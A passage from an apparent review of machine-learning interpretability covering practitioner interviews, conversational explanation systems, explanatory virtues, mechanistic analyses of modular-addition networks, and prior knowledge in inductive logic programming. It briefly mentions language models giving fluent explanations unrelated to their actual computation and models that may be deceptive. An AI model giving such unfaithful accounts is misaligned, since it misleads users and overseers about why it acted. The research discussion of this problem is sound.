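P(d | h) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. In a circle, the analyst keeps her rules for calculating P(d | h) and only changes how strongly she believes each hypothesis. Suppose she considers just two, "the model favours high earners" and "the model favours careful people". After a thousand applicants, she might be almost certain of the second because it fits less badly than the first, but she would never think of a repayment record. In a coil, she has to build a new link between hypothesis and data. Arecchi compares the circle to climbing one mountain of probability and the coil to jumping to another peak.

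He also makes the much broader claim that no computer can make this jump, which the contrast does not require. He writes about texts and scientific observation, and the poem is an illustration, not an experiment. Applying the contrast to learned models requires a way to tell which process is occurring.

One way to test whether understanding has grown is to have the analyst predict the model's output for a new set of cases after each study. If her predictions after the third study are the same as after the first, she has made no progress, however much richer her descriptions have become. If she now gets cases right that she previously got wrong, she has learned something about the model's behaviour. As in other prediction tests, the old and new views should predict different outputs for some of the cases, as they do for the two applicants without debts. An analyst who wants to understand the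 network's calculation would have to predict something else, such as what happens when she switches off part of the network.

An analyst who keeps arriving at the same findings may already have understood the whole model. For example, one careful reading is enough to learn everything in the two-test pneumonia tree. Someone with different training or tools can check whether there is more to find. If she finds something new, the first analyst was limited by the categories he used.

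### What practitioners describe

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and software companies, to learn how they go about understanding models. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. Many interviewees treated interpretability as something a team keeps working towards, not a property that a model has or lacks.

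The work of understanding a model starts before it is built, when its builders ask business staff which inputs make sense, and continues after it is in use, when monitoring reveals something odd. A doctor who works on models that predict deaths in hospital described holding feedback meetings about every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again". A consultant said that a model's most important inputs are usually banal, and that novel ones start to appear around the fifth or sixth in order of importance.

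Interviewees also compared mental models much as the analyst and the loan officer did. A healthcare data scientist said that outside perspectives sometimes revealed a badly coded input and sometimes a discovery nobody on her team had thought of. But the experts were sometimes wrong. The consultant used the word "superstition" for a client's firm but false beliefs about its own business.

These interviews show that practitioners experience interpretation as a process, but nobody tested whether later interpretations were better. Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and most were data scientists. Their accounts are also hard to use as evidence of deeper understanding of the same model, because teams often compared successive versions, and part of what they learned was about a model that had changed.

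A second analysis can give a different result even when neither the model nor the analyst's ideas have changed. A data scientist in finance found that LIME, a popular tool for explaining single predictions, gave very different explanations depending on the random seed. An analyst should therefore run such a tool several times within one study before treating a difference between two studies as a finding.

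### Explanation by dialogue

If understanding develops over time, a fixed explanation will be too detailed for some users and too shallow for others. In *Explanation as a process*, Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) propose letting users ask for more detail for as long as they want. They demonstrate this with an ILP system that learned two rules for when one living being "tracks down" another: a carnivore tracks down a herbivore, and a herbivore tracks down a plant.

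A user can ask for three levels of explanation. If she asks what "tracks down" means, she gets the two general rules. If she asks why Bobby tracks down a certain dandelion, she learns that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. She can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore and learn that he is a rabbit, and so on until she reaches a plain fact. The program has no further reasons to give for that fact, but she can ask for a picture. The program gets these answers from the logical proof that Bobby tracks down the dandelion, which it stores as a tree, so every answer is a real step in the model's reasoning.

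In Arecchi's terms this is a circle, because the tree is complete before the user asks her first question. She may learn a great deal from it, but only what the program's background knowledge and rules already contain. Finzel and colleagues left out carnivorous plants, for example, so a user who drills down will never reach the question of whether a Venus flytrap tracks down a fly. Their system is a proof of concept, and an experiment is needed to find out whether people understand a model better by drilling down than by reading everything at once.

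A language model can do more than return prepared answers. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help people to understand it, as a good teacher would. Their "agentic interpretability" has three parts:

- The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that the user didn't ask for.
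- The explanation develops over many turns of conversation.
- The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user builds up her own mental model of the system.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal parts, but the two can be combined. They imagine researchers disabling parts of a network while asking it about the effects, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. All their examples are hypothetical, and they argue for a research programme rather than report results.

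Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) state two objections to the proposal in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. First, the user's final beliefs depend on the path of the conversation, so it is difficult to repeat the analysis or compare two methods fairly. Second, a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the output. If a chatbot rejects a loan application and says that the applicant's income was too low, that explanation is another output and may have little to do with the reason it rejected the application.

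Kim and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledge that conversations vary enormously between users, and suggest testing methods on language models that play the user. The model could also write a summary at the end for others to check. They concede that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, but think a person and a model might find out together by working through hypothetical cases. They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes uses in which a model may be deceptive.

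Dependence on the path is the less serious problem. Two analysts who reach the same correct predictions by different routes have lost nothing, but it matters if their predictions differ. An unfaithful explanation is harder to deal with, because a user can't recognise it by reading it, and a written summary would preserve the mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest a test that would help with both problems. After the conversation, the user predicts how the model will treat new cases, much as readers of logic programs did for Muggleton and colleagues. The test can reveal a false account of the model's behaviour, but not a false account of how the model calculates.

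### Correcting misreadings by conversation

A language model can also conduct the conversation while ordinary programs calculate the explanations, so nobody has to rely on the language model's account of itself. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built such a system in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) to correct the common mistake of drawing conclusions that an explanation cannot support.

The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The participants studied three explanations of why a neural network had given a man called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit-card limit. The first showed how much each input had raised or lowered his score, and the second showed the smallest changes that would have led to a different outcome. The third was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, a set of curves showing how his score would change if one input took other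 values.

Participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but few noticed what it left out. All nine ranked the inputs by importance using the shape or steepness of the ICE curves, which show only what would happen if a value changed, not how much the present value contributed. Four made the opposite mistake, using an input's contribution to Alex's score to predict what would happen if its value rose. Some participants kept their misreading of the first explanation even when they could ask a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation, because the chatbot never corrected the misreading.

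The Explanation Navigator therefore adds a step in which it identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that. If it can't, the system gives the reason and then supplies an explanation that can.

For the online experiment, 316 people were divided among six groups. Each person saw either contributions or ICE curves, in one of three conditions: the explanation alone, a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, or the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This table shows how often people recognised that:

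| Condition | Contributions | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large effects, and all the differences within each column are statistically significant. The chatbots might simply have taught people to tick "cannot tell" more often, but then people using the full Navigator should have done worse on the four questions that did have an answer. They did better, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation. (The overall accuracies that Xuan and colleagues report for contributions are less reliable. Two of the three are four to five points higher than these separate results imply.)

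The experiment provides less evidence about why the Navigator works. Its designers had given it a list of the misreadings they found in the interviews, and the test covered the same types of question, so it may do worse with mistakes that nobody has listed. People with a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. No group in the online study used a chatbot that supplied extra explanations without pointing out limits, so the evidence that extra explanations alone would not be enough comes from nine interviews. The test followed immediately and measured how well people understood an explanation rather than the model itself.

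Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the questions that could not be answered from the explanation. They did much better on the test than the other groups, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand.

### When is a changed interpretation a better one?

The credit analyst replaced one interpretation with another, and she may well do so again. Research on neural networks raises the same problem, since two teams have produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid and contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between such accounts. They call these criteria explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For an explanation E, the virtues include:

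- Accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data it was made to explain.
- Precision is how narrowly E limits what the data could be. "The model looks at finances" rules out almost nothing.
- Unification is how well E connects separate observations, beyond accounting for each one on its own.
- Consistency means that E doesn't contradict itself.
- Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates E, and these can rank explanations differently.
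- Falsifiability means that E makes predictions that could turn out wrong.
- Fruitfulness is the probability that E gives to data that nobody had when E was made.
- Being hard to vary means that no small change to E would improve its fit by more than it adds to its complexity.

They also value explanations that appeal to general laws. By these criteria, "the model favours people with a repayment record" is a better explanation than "the model favours careful people", because it connects the credit-card result with the complaint and predicted which of the two invented applicants would score higher.

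Hard-to-varyness is the most interesting of these criteria here, because a defender of the old view could rescue it with an exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

with both terms measured in the same units, such as bits. Suppose that "favours careful people" has a log accuracy of −40 and a complexity of 20, which makes −60. Adding "except those who have never borrowed" might improve the fit to −25 and raise the complexity to 28, which makes −53. The original view was easy to vary, then, since a small change improved it. The rival view might come to −46 and be better than either.

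However, the definition does not guarantee that an analyst will find the rival, because it compares an explanation only with its near neighbours, and no small edit turns "careful people with an exception" into "people with a repayment record". Both could be local maxima, so an analyst who keeps making small improvements may end up at the top of the wrong one, as on Arecchi's mountain. To choose between the two accounts, she has to compare their totals or, better, see which one predicts new cases.

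Simplicity can also mislead the analyst. Once she has learned the term "thin file", her explanation becomes shorter without becoming more accurate. Fruitfulness is the safest guide, because neither a new term nor an exception added afterwards can help an account predict unseen cases.

Without such a check, people may use repeated analysis to confirm a mistaken first guess. Two participants in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues did this when they could see all three explanations side by side. One had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, noticed that the contributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that he had read the curves correctly. The other made a similar misreading and found support for it because the smallest set of changes did not include the input. A third participant couldn't make sense of the contributions and went back to the curves. Nine interviews are too few to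 show how common such mistaken confirmation is.

Comparing notes with colleagues doesn't always prevent this either. A user-experience researcher told Hong and colleagues that when enough people around you trust a system, you tend to go along with them, and assumptions build on earlier assumptions. In the credit case, the officer's view was useful because both women wrote down their predictions before seeing the scores. If the analyst had explained her theory first, the officer might have agreed with it, and they would never have looked at the five applicants with long careers.

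Xuan and colleagues based their Navigator on research into how people give up misconceptions. According to that research, naming the wrong idea, explaining why it is wrong and giving the right one works better than giving the right one alone. An analyst could do the same for the next person who studies the model by reporting the discarded view that it favours careful people, along with the evidence against that view, the applicant who had no debts and scored 44.

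## How did explanations of one simple kind of network change over repeated analyses?

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to explain how small neural networks do modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero at a fixed limit. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. The task suits repeated analysis because the answer to every sum is known and a network small enough to examine in full can learn it. All the groups wanted a mechanistic explanation, an account of the algorithm that the network's weights carry out. Their explanations have changed several times, but most groups trained their own networks, so a new explanation sometimes reflects a different network rather than a better analysis.

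### Adding the angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these and did badly on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

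According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For example, each hour on a twelve-hour clock spans 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding them gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. To add the angles x and y, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

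cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 240° and 180°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer a score of cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the twelve-hour clock score cos 30° = 0.87. With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score more than 0.998.

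The network widens the margin by repeating the calculation on several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. For example, on a second twelve-hour circle with consecutive hours 150° apart, the answers 1 and 3 score −0.87, while 2 still scores 1. The scores from both circles add up to 2 for the right answer and 1 for the best wrong answers. The trained network used five circles.

Part of the evidence came from fitting waves to the network's parts. The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single circle. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of their variation.

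The interventions are more convincing than patterns in the weights, which might not affect the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five circles from the scores sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five circles reduced it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions that link the neurons to the scores made the network worse than guessing. The network clearly depends on these waves, but a different algorithm might use them too.

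### The same sum by averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described such an algorithm. They compared two types of transformer on sums with a limit of 59. One had ordinary attention, which sets how much weight the transformer gives each part of its input. The other gave both inputs a fixed, equal weight. The difference matters because the identities above require multiplying cos x by cos y, and attention provides a way to multiply.

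Without it, the network can average the two points instead. For 8 and 6 the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), and their average is (−0.75, −0.43). This lies at 210°, halfway between the inputs, and doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60° again. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the same line through the centre, either at 30° or at 210°, and both double to 60°. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the pizza. They called the earlier one the clock.

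The network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ordinary neurons can calculate absolute values. In the simplest version, the network estimates the cosine of the doubled angle as 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same subtraction on axes turned by 45° gives 0.61 for the sine. These two numbers point to about 63°, which is closer to 2 than to any other hour. (The trained networks used a more complicated approximation.)

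The average of two points on a circle is

cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

so its distance from the centre depends on the gap between the inputs. For 8 and 6 half the gap is 30°, and the distance is cos 30° = 0.87. Other pairs that add up to 2 do better or worse:

| Sum | Gap between the inputs | Distance of the average from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 0.87 |
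| 9 + 5 | 120° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 0 |

The average for 10 + 4 falls on the centre, as does the average for 9 + 3, which should give 0. The network therefore cannot distinguish these two sums on this circle.

The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

clock: cos(x + y − z)

pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The last factor is always 1 for the right answer, so the clock's score should be the same for every sum, while the pizza's should fall as the inputs move apart.

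Zhong and colleagues tested this with a measure they called distance irrelevance. It compares how much the right answer's score varies among sums with the same gap to how much it varies overall. A low value means the gap accounts for most of the variation. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They also measured how a small change to each input would affect the scores. The effects of the two inputs were almost identical in the fixed-attention network, as they should be if it merely averages its inputs, but not in the other.

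In their best test, they stripped the fixed-attention network down to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 33%, with no correct answers at certain gaps. The pizza account had predicted which sums the network would get wrong. Under the same treatment, the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the gap.

The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on a single circle, while the clock formula explained 75%. An analyst who had tried only the clock formula might have been fairly satisfied with 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) quantified this risk with artificial scores. Each formula explained 81% of the variation in scores generated by the other.

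Zhong and colleagues refuted the expectation that similar networks would learn the same algorithm. Networks switched between the pizza and clock algorithms as the researchers changed the strength of attention, and some probably combined the two. These results did not refute the explanation of the original network, since the researchers' own network with ordinary attention seemed to work the same way.

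Both explanations also covered only some of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may have used slightly distorted circles. But some placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

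### Matrices or cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the first explanation from clocks to groups. A group is a set of things that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. Unlike in addition, the order of the steps can change the result. For example, swapping the first two cards and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

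A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. On a clock, the matrices are rotations. For the cards, the simplest useful representation is a single number, +1 for a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd one. Two odd reorderings combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. This number only narrows the answer to half of the 120 reorderings. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120.

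The proposed algorithm, with ρ(a) as the matrix for a, has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal of the result.

The diagonal sum is largest when the matrix that undoes c also undoes ab, that is, when c is the right answer. For rotations, the score is 2 cos(x + y − z), twice the clock formula. The new account thus described the clock in more general terms and extended it to tasks that don't involve angles.

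In a network trained on the five cards, the number and the 4 × 4 matrices together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the rest did not affect the error. But networks that started from different random weights learned different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not its details, so nobody can explain one network by studying another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still says that researchers discover only after training which representations a network uses.

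Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), but came to a different conclusion. On a twelve-hour clock, the numbers {0, 3, 6, 9} form a subgroup, because adding any two of them gives one of the four. Shifting all four by the same amount gives a coset, such as {1, 4, 7, 10} or {2, 5, 8, 11}. Since 8 is in {2, 5, 8, 11} and 6 is in {0, 3, 6, 9}, 8 + 6 must be in {2, 5, 8, 11}. By the same reasoning, the subgroup {0, 4, 8} places the answer in {2, 6, 10}, so the answer must be 2, the only number in both sets.

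Reorderings of cards also have cosets, such as the set of 24 reorderings that move the first card to third place. On this account, the network narrows down the answer by finding cosets that contain it, so it does not need to multiply matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, just as the reorderings permute the five cards. In the simplest case, a neuron's weight for an input depends only on where the input's matrix sends one of these points, so it can take only five values. The 24 reorderings that share a value form a coset. The two earlier teams had therefore described the same weights in different terms.

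Wu and colleagues also showed how such neurons pick out the right answer. With p and q standing for any two of the points and u for a fixed direction, the score of an answer c is

−Σ [p · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q] × max(0, u · (p − q))

Each pair of points p and q can lower the score. If c is correct, the matrix ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) leaves every point where it is, so the term in square brackets is largest when p and q are the same point. In that case p − q is zero, so nothing is deducted. If c is wrong, the matrix moves some point q onto a different point p, and the full deduction can apply.

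Besides translating between two vocabularies, this supplied a missing step. Chughtai and colleagues had found the product of the matrices in the neurons, but simple neurons cannot multiply two matrices directly. The formula shows how they manage without direct multiplication. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, and notes that a property of its own mathematical construction is essentially equivalent to their main claim.

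### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues did not want to rely on how well their formula fitted. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a number that the network's accuracy is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. The program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
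2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer is ahead in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. If that difference is too small to cancel the lead, it counts the pair as correct.

A bad explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the program can guarantee little or nothing. The program must also be faster than trying every pair of inputs, which would prove the accuracy without any explanation.

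For the five cards, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the program took a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete, although the result depends partly on how skilfully they turned other people's explanations into proofs.

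The test is stricter than measuring the share of variation explained, because everything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee. A failure is less informative, since for the other 55% of networks the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but the estimate of the differences too pessimistic. Even a good guarantee does not rule out a second, equally good explanation.

The explanation that passed the strictest test is also the hardest to understand. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the clock explanation, but the points in four-dimensional space mean little to people who have never studied group theory. All of these papers test their explanations against networks without testing them on readers, so they do not show how comprehensible the networks became to anyone but their authors.

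### One algorithm for every network?

Exact cosets could not explain the original networks, whose limits, 113 and 59, are prime. A clock with a prime number of hours has no subgroups except zero alone and the whole clock. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) therefore defined approximate cosets, which are numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On a 59-hour circle where each step covers 17/59 of a turn, seven steps come to almost exactly two turns. The numbers nearest to 0 are therefore 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A neuron that responds strongly to 0 will respond almost as strongly to these numbers.

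An approximate coset narrows down the answer less than an exact one, but several together can still isolate it. The twelve-hour example, in which two cosets had only the number 2 in common, is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem, so McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They first expected to find the exact version in networks whose limit is not prime. Those networks were more likely to learn circles with exact cosets, but they often learned only one such circle and also used circles without exact cosets. The neurons behaved similarly in both cases, and the researchers gave up their first hypothesis.

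The new account made the testable prediction that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the limit. According to its theorem, four randomly chosen circles are enough for a limit of 113 to have at least an even chance of a margin of a tenth of a point per circle between right and wrong answers. A limit of 10,000 needs only eight. The number of circles in the trained networks did follow a logarithmic curve, whether or not the networks used attention.

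McCracken and colleagues also replaced the first-layer neurons of many networks, from one to four layers deep, with idealised waves. The networks remained accurate across a wide range of training conditions. Earlier studies had mostly analysed a few one-layer networks, so this work covered a much wider range.

They achieved this partly by making the explanation less specific. Their algorithm chooses some circles and uses neurons that respond to approximate cosets, but it leaves out how the network combines its inputs, which is where clock and pizza differ. They compare clock and pizza to versions of a search program that store their data differently. This is reasonable, but it means the shared algorithm cannot predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, which the pizza account could. They have not tested groups between the two extremes of clocks and reorderings, although they conjecture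 that all groups will fit. They also found, but could not explain, that plain networks without attention use every possible circle if they have one layer and no trainable embeddings, and far fewer otherwise.

### Are clock and pizza different?

Later that year, some of the same researchers went further, arguing in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They reanalyzed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the clock network's attention had already added the angles, the sums should have formed a circle in the first layer of neurons after it. They filled a disc instead, as in the pizza network. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together.

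The explanation lies in how the neurons' waves line up. Before its non-linear step, a first-layer neuron adds a wave for each input:

cos(x + s) + cos(y + t) = 2 cos((x − y + s − t)/2) × cos((x + y + s + t)/2)

If the shifts s and t are equal in every neuron, all the neurons stop responding when the inputs are opposite each other, which is the weakness of the pizza. If the shifts vary independently, some neurons always respond, whatever the gap between the inputs, and the sums lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were mostly close to equal in transformers with either kind of attention. Networks that received the two inputs side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

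They have corrected an error, since a network that everyone took for a clock has a first layer like a pizza's. Their claim that the algorithm is the same is less secure. They write that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all their measures, but in their own table they report a "very strong difference" in how evenly the two inputs affect the scores. They also report in an appendix that ordinary attention gives some first-layer neurons a wave in the sum of the inputs, which fixed attention cannot produce by averaging. So attention does some, but not all, of the multiplication that the clock account attributed to it. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that some networks mix the two methods.

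Whether the networks all use a single algorithm also depends on how loosely one defines "algorithm". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that every network approximates the same map from a torus to a circle, but in different steps. That map takes two angles to their sum, which is modular addition in geometric form, so saying that the networks share it adds little to saying that they solve the task with circles.

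Some networks do produce scores that hardly depend on the gap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network it trained on sums with a limit of 31, compared with 0.85 for the original clock network. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula hardly improved the fit. This doesn't prove that those networks add angles in the way first described, because networks with a torus in the first layer also have high distance irrelevance. An analyst would have to look inside the networks to find out which method they use.

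*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found the waves in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. Changing the network's weights confirmed that its accuracy depends on the waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compares three idealised designs, built from cosine waves, square waves or both, and proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. Showing that a design works therefore cannot establish that a trained network uses it.

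### From clock faces to language models

In modular addition, an analyst can check every input, and clock and pizza networks answer all of them correctly. The dispute is therefore about how the networks calculate their answers, and it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the answers of an intact network. It could matter more in larger models. *Math for AI safety* points out that two networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm they learned.

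The toy task gives better evidence about methods than about larger models. A formula can explain 81% of the scores from a different algorithm on a clock face, so analysts of language models should not trust a similar figure until they have tested a rival explanation. Success on the toy task is weaker evidence of what will work elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a single small circuit, while larger models use many circuits for harder tasks.

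Part of the explanation has carried over to a language model, with an important change. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Meta's Llama model works out sums with hours, months and weekdays. The model adds in ordinary decimal numbers and uses the same neurons for all three, rather than a circle of twelve for months and a circle of seven for weekdays, as the earlier papers might suggest. The neurons' responses repeat with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. For example, one neuron responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, which are ten hours apart.

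*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general mechanism justifies some trust in how the model will handle new sums, as long as the mechanism continues to control the output. This is hard to check in a model with billions of weights, because other parts may also affect the answer. Researchers knew from the work on small networks to look for waves and circles, but they had to study Llama itself to learn that its circles repeat every ten numbers.

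## How can analysts supply background knowledge before training?

The groups that studied modular addition trained their networks on examples alone and then had to work out from the weights what the networks had learned. An analyst who already knows something about the subject can specify that knowledge before training, so that she recognises at least part of the finished model. The knowledge can be facts and relations, the form that rules may take, the likely values of a parameter, or the shape of an effect.

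Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, distinguish four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of models the algorithm may choose from, the training objective, and a final check on the finished model. What the analyst states largely determines where it goes:

| What the analyst states | Example | Where it usually enters |
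|---|---|---|
| Facts and relations | A parent is a father or a mother | The data |
| The permitted form of rules | No more than two conditions per rule | The set of allowed models |
| Likely values | Each year of age adds about 0.04 to the score | The training objective |
| The shape of an effect | Risk never falls with age | Any of the four |

*Rule Learning with Monotonicity Constraints* (Kotlowski and Slowinski, 2009) first changes the training data until they respect the expected direction of an effect, and then learns rules from them. An analyst who expects predictions to rise with age could instead allow only linear formulas with a positive weight on age, add a penalty to the objective for every fall in the curve, or train without constraints and reject any model that breaks the condition. If she changes the data, later users can't see where the original data contradicted her expectation.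 A final check leaves the data intact, but she may end up without a model.

Restricting the set of possible models can let analysts name parts that would otherwise have no names. Beckh and colleagues describe a biological network in which each neuron stands for a gene or a known group of genes, and each connection for a known influence, so a biologist can read the wiring diagram immediately. The wiring limits which inputs each neuron can receive, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained neuron tracks the biological activity its name suggests.

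### Facts and templates in inductive logic programming

An ILP system starts with background knowledge B and a set of examples E, some positive and some negative. It looks for rules H that meet two conditions:

- B and H together entail every positive example.
- B and H together entail none of the negative examples.

A set of statements entails an example if the example follows from them by logic. Suppose that B says that Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Cara's father and Cara is Dan's mother. The positive examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Cara and Bob is a grandparent of Dan. The negative ones are that Ann is a grandparent of Bob and that Ann is a grandparent of Dan. One common way to search is to start with a rule that is too general and add conditions:

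1. "X is a grandparent of Y", with no conditions, entails all four examples, including the two negative ones.
2. "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z" makes Ann a grandparent of everybody, so it still entails both negative examples.
3. "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the father of Y" entails only that Ann is a grandparent of Cara. The system keeps this rule.
4. The system starts again for Bob and Dan, and finds the rule with "father" first and "mother" second.

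These two rules meet both conditions, but they give wrong answers for most other families. Under them, a man does not count as a grandparent of his son's son, because no example included two fathers in a row.

Now suppose the analyst adds to B that a parent is a father or a mother. The system can then explain the same four examples with one rule, "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y", which is right for every family. The definition of "parent" contains no information about grandparents, but it changes what the system learns by letting one short rule cover both positive examples.

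That rule, the pair of narrower rules, and a bare list of the two positive examples all satisfy the two conditions. To choose among them, the system needs a further criterion, usually a preference for shorter programs, and the background knowledge determines which programs are short.

An analyst can also restrict the form of the rules with templates. Metagol, the system that Muggleton and colleagues used in the chemistry experiment, works in this way. The grandparent rule fits the "chain" template:

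P(X,Y) if Q(X,Z) and R(Z,Y)

The system may replace P, Q and R with any relations it knows, but it can't move X, Y and Z. If B contains ten relations, then without the template a rule with two conditions could use any of the ten in each condition and any of the three variables in each of the condition's two places, which gives 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible rules. The template reduces this to 10 × 10 = 100. Without "parent", the system needs four of these rules to define "grandparent" fully, and there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four rules from a hundred. If "parent" is added as an eleventh relation, there are 121 possible rules, and the system needs only one of them.

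Templates can also put the right answer out of reach. Siblings share a parent, so the natural rule is "sibling(X,Y) if parent(Z,X) and parent(Z,Y)", which is not a chain. A system limited to chains can't learn it from "parent" alone, however many examples it sees. It can if the analyst also supplies "child", because X is then a child of Z and Z is a parent of Y. (Both versions make everyone her own sibling, which takes another condition to exclude.)

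Metagol can invent a relation such as "parent", but it gives the relation a meaningless name, so the analyst has to work out what it means. She avoids this work if she supplies the relation herself. Supplied relations can also help with ordinary decision trees, as the differences between the pieces' positions did in Michie's chess experiment.

### Likely values, and which question to ask next

A doctor may know roughly how much each year of age adds to a risk score without knowing the exact figure. She can state this as a prior, a probability distribution over the values of a parameter before the algorithm has seen any data. Suppose she says 0.04, give or take 0.01, while a small set of patient records suggests 0.10, give or take 0.03. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the combined estimate weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty:

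(0.04/0.01² + 0.10/0.03²) / (1/0.01² + 1/0.03²) = 0.046

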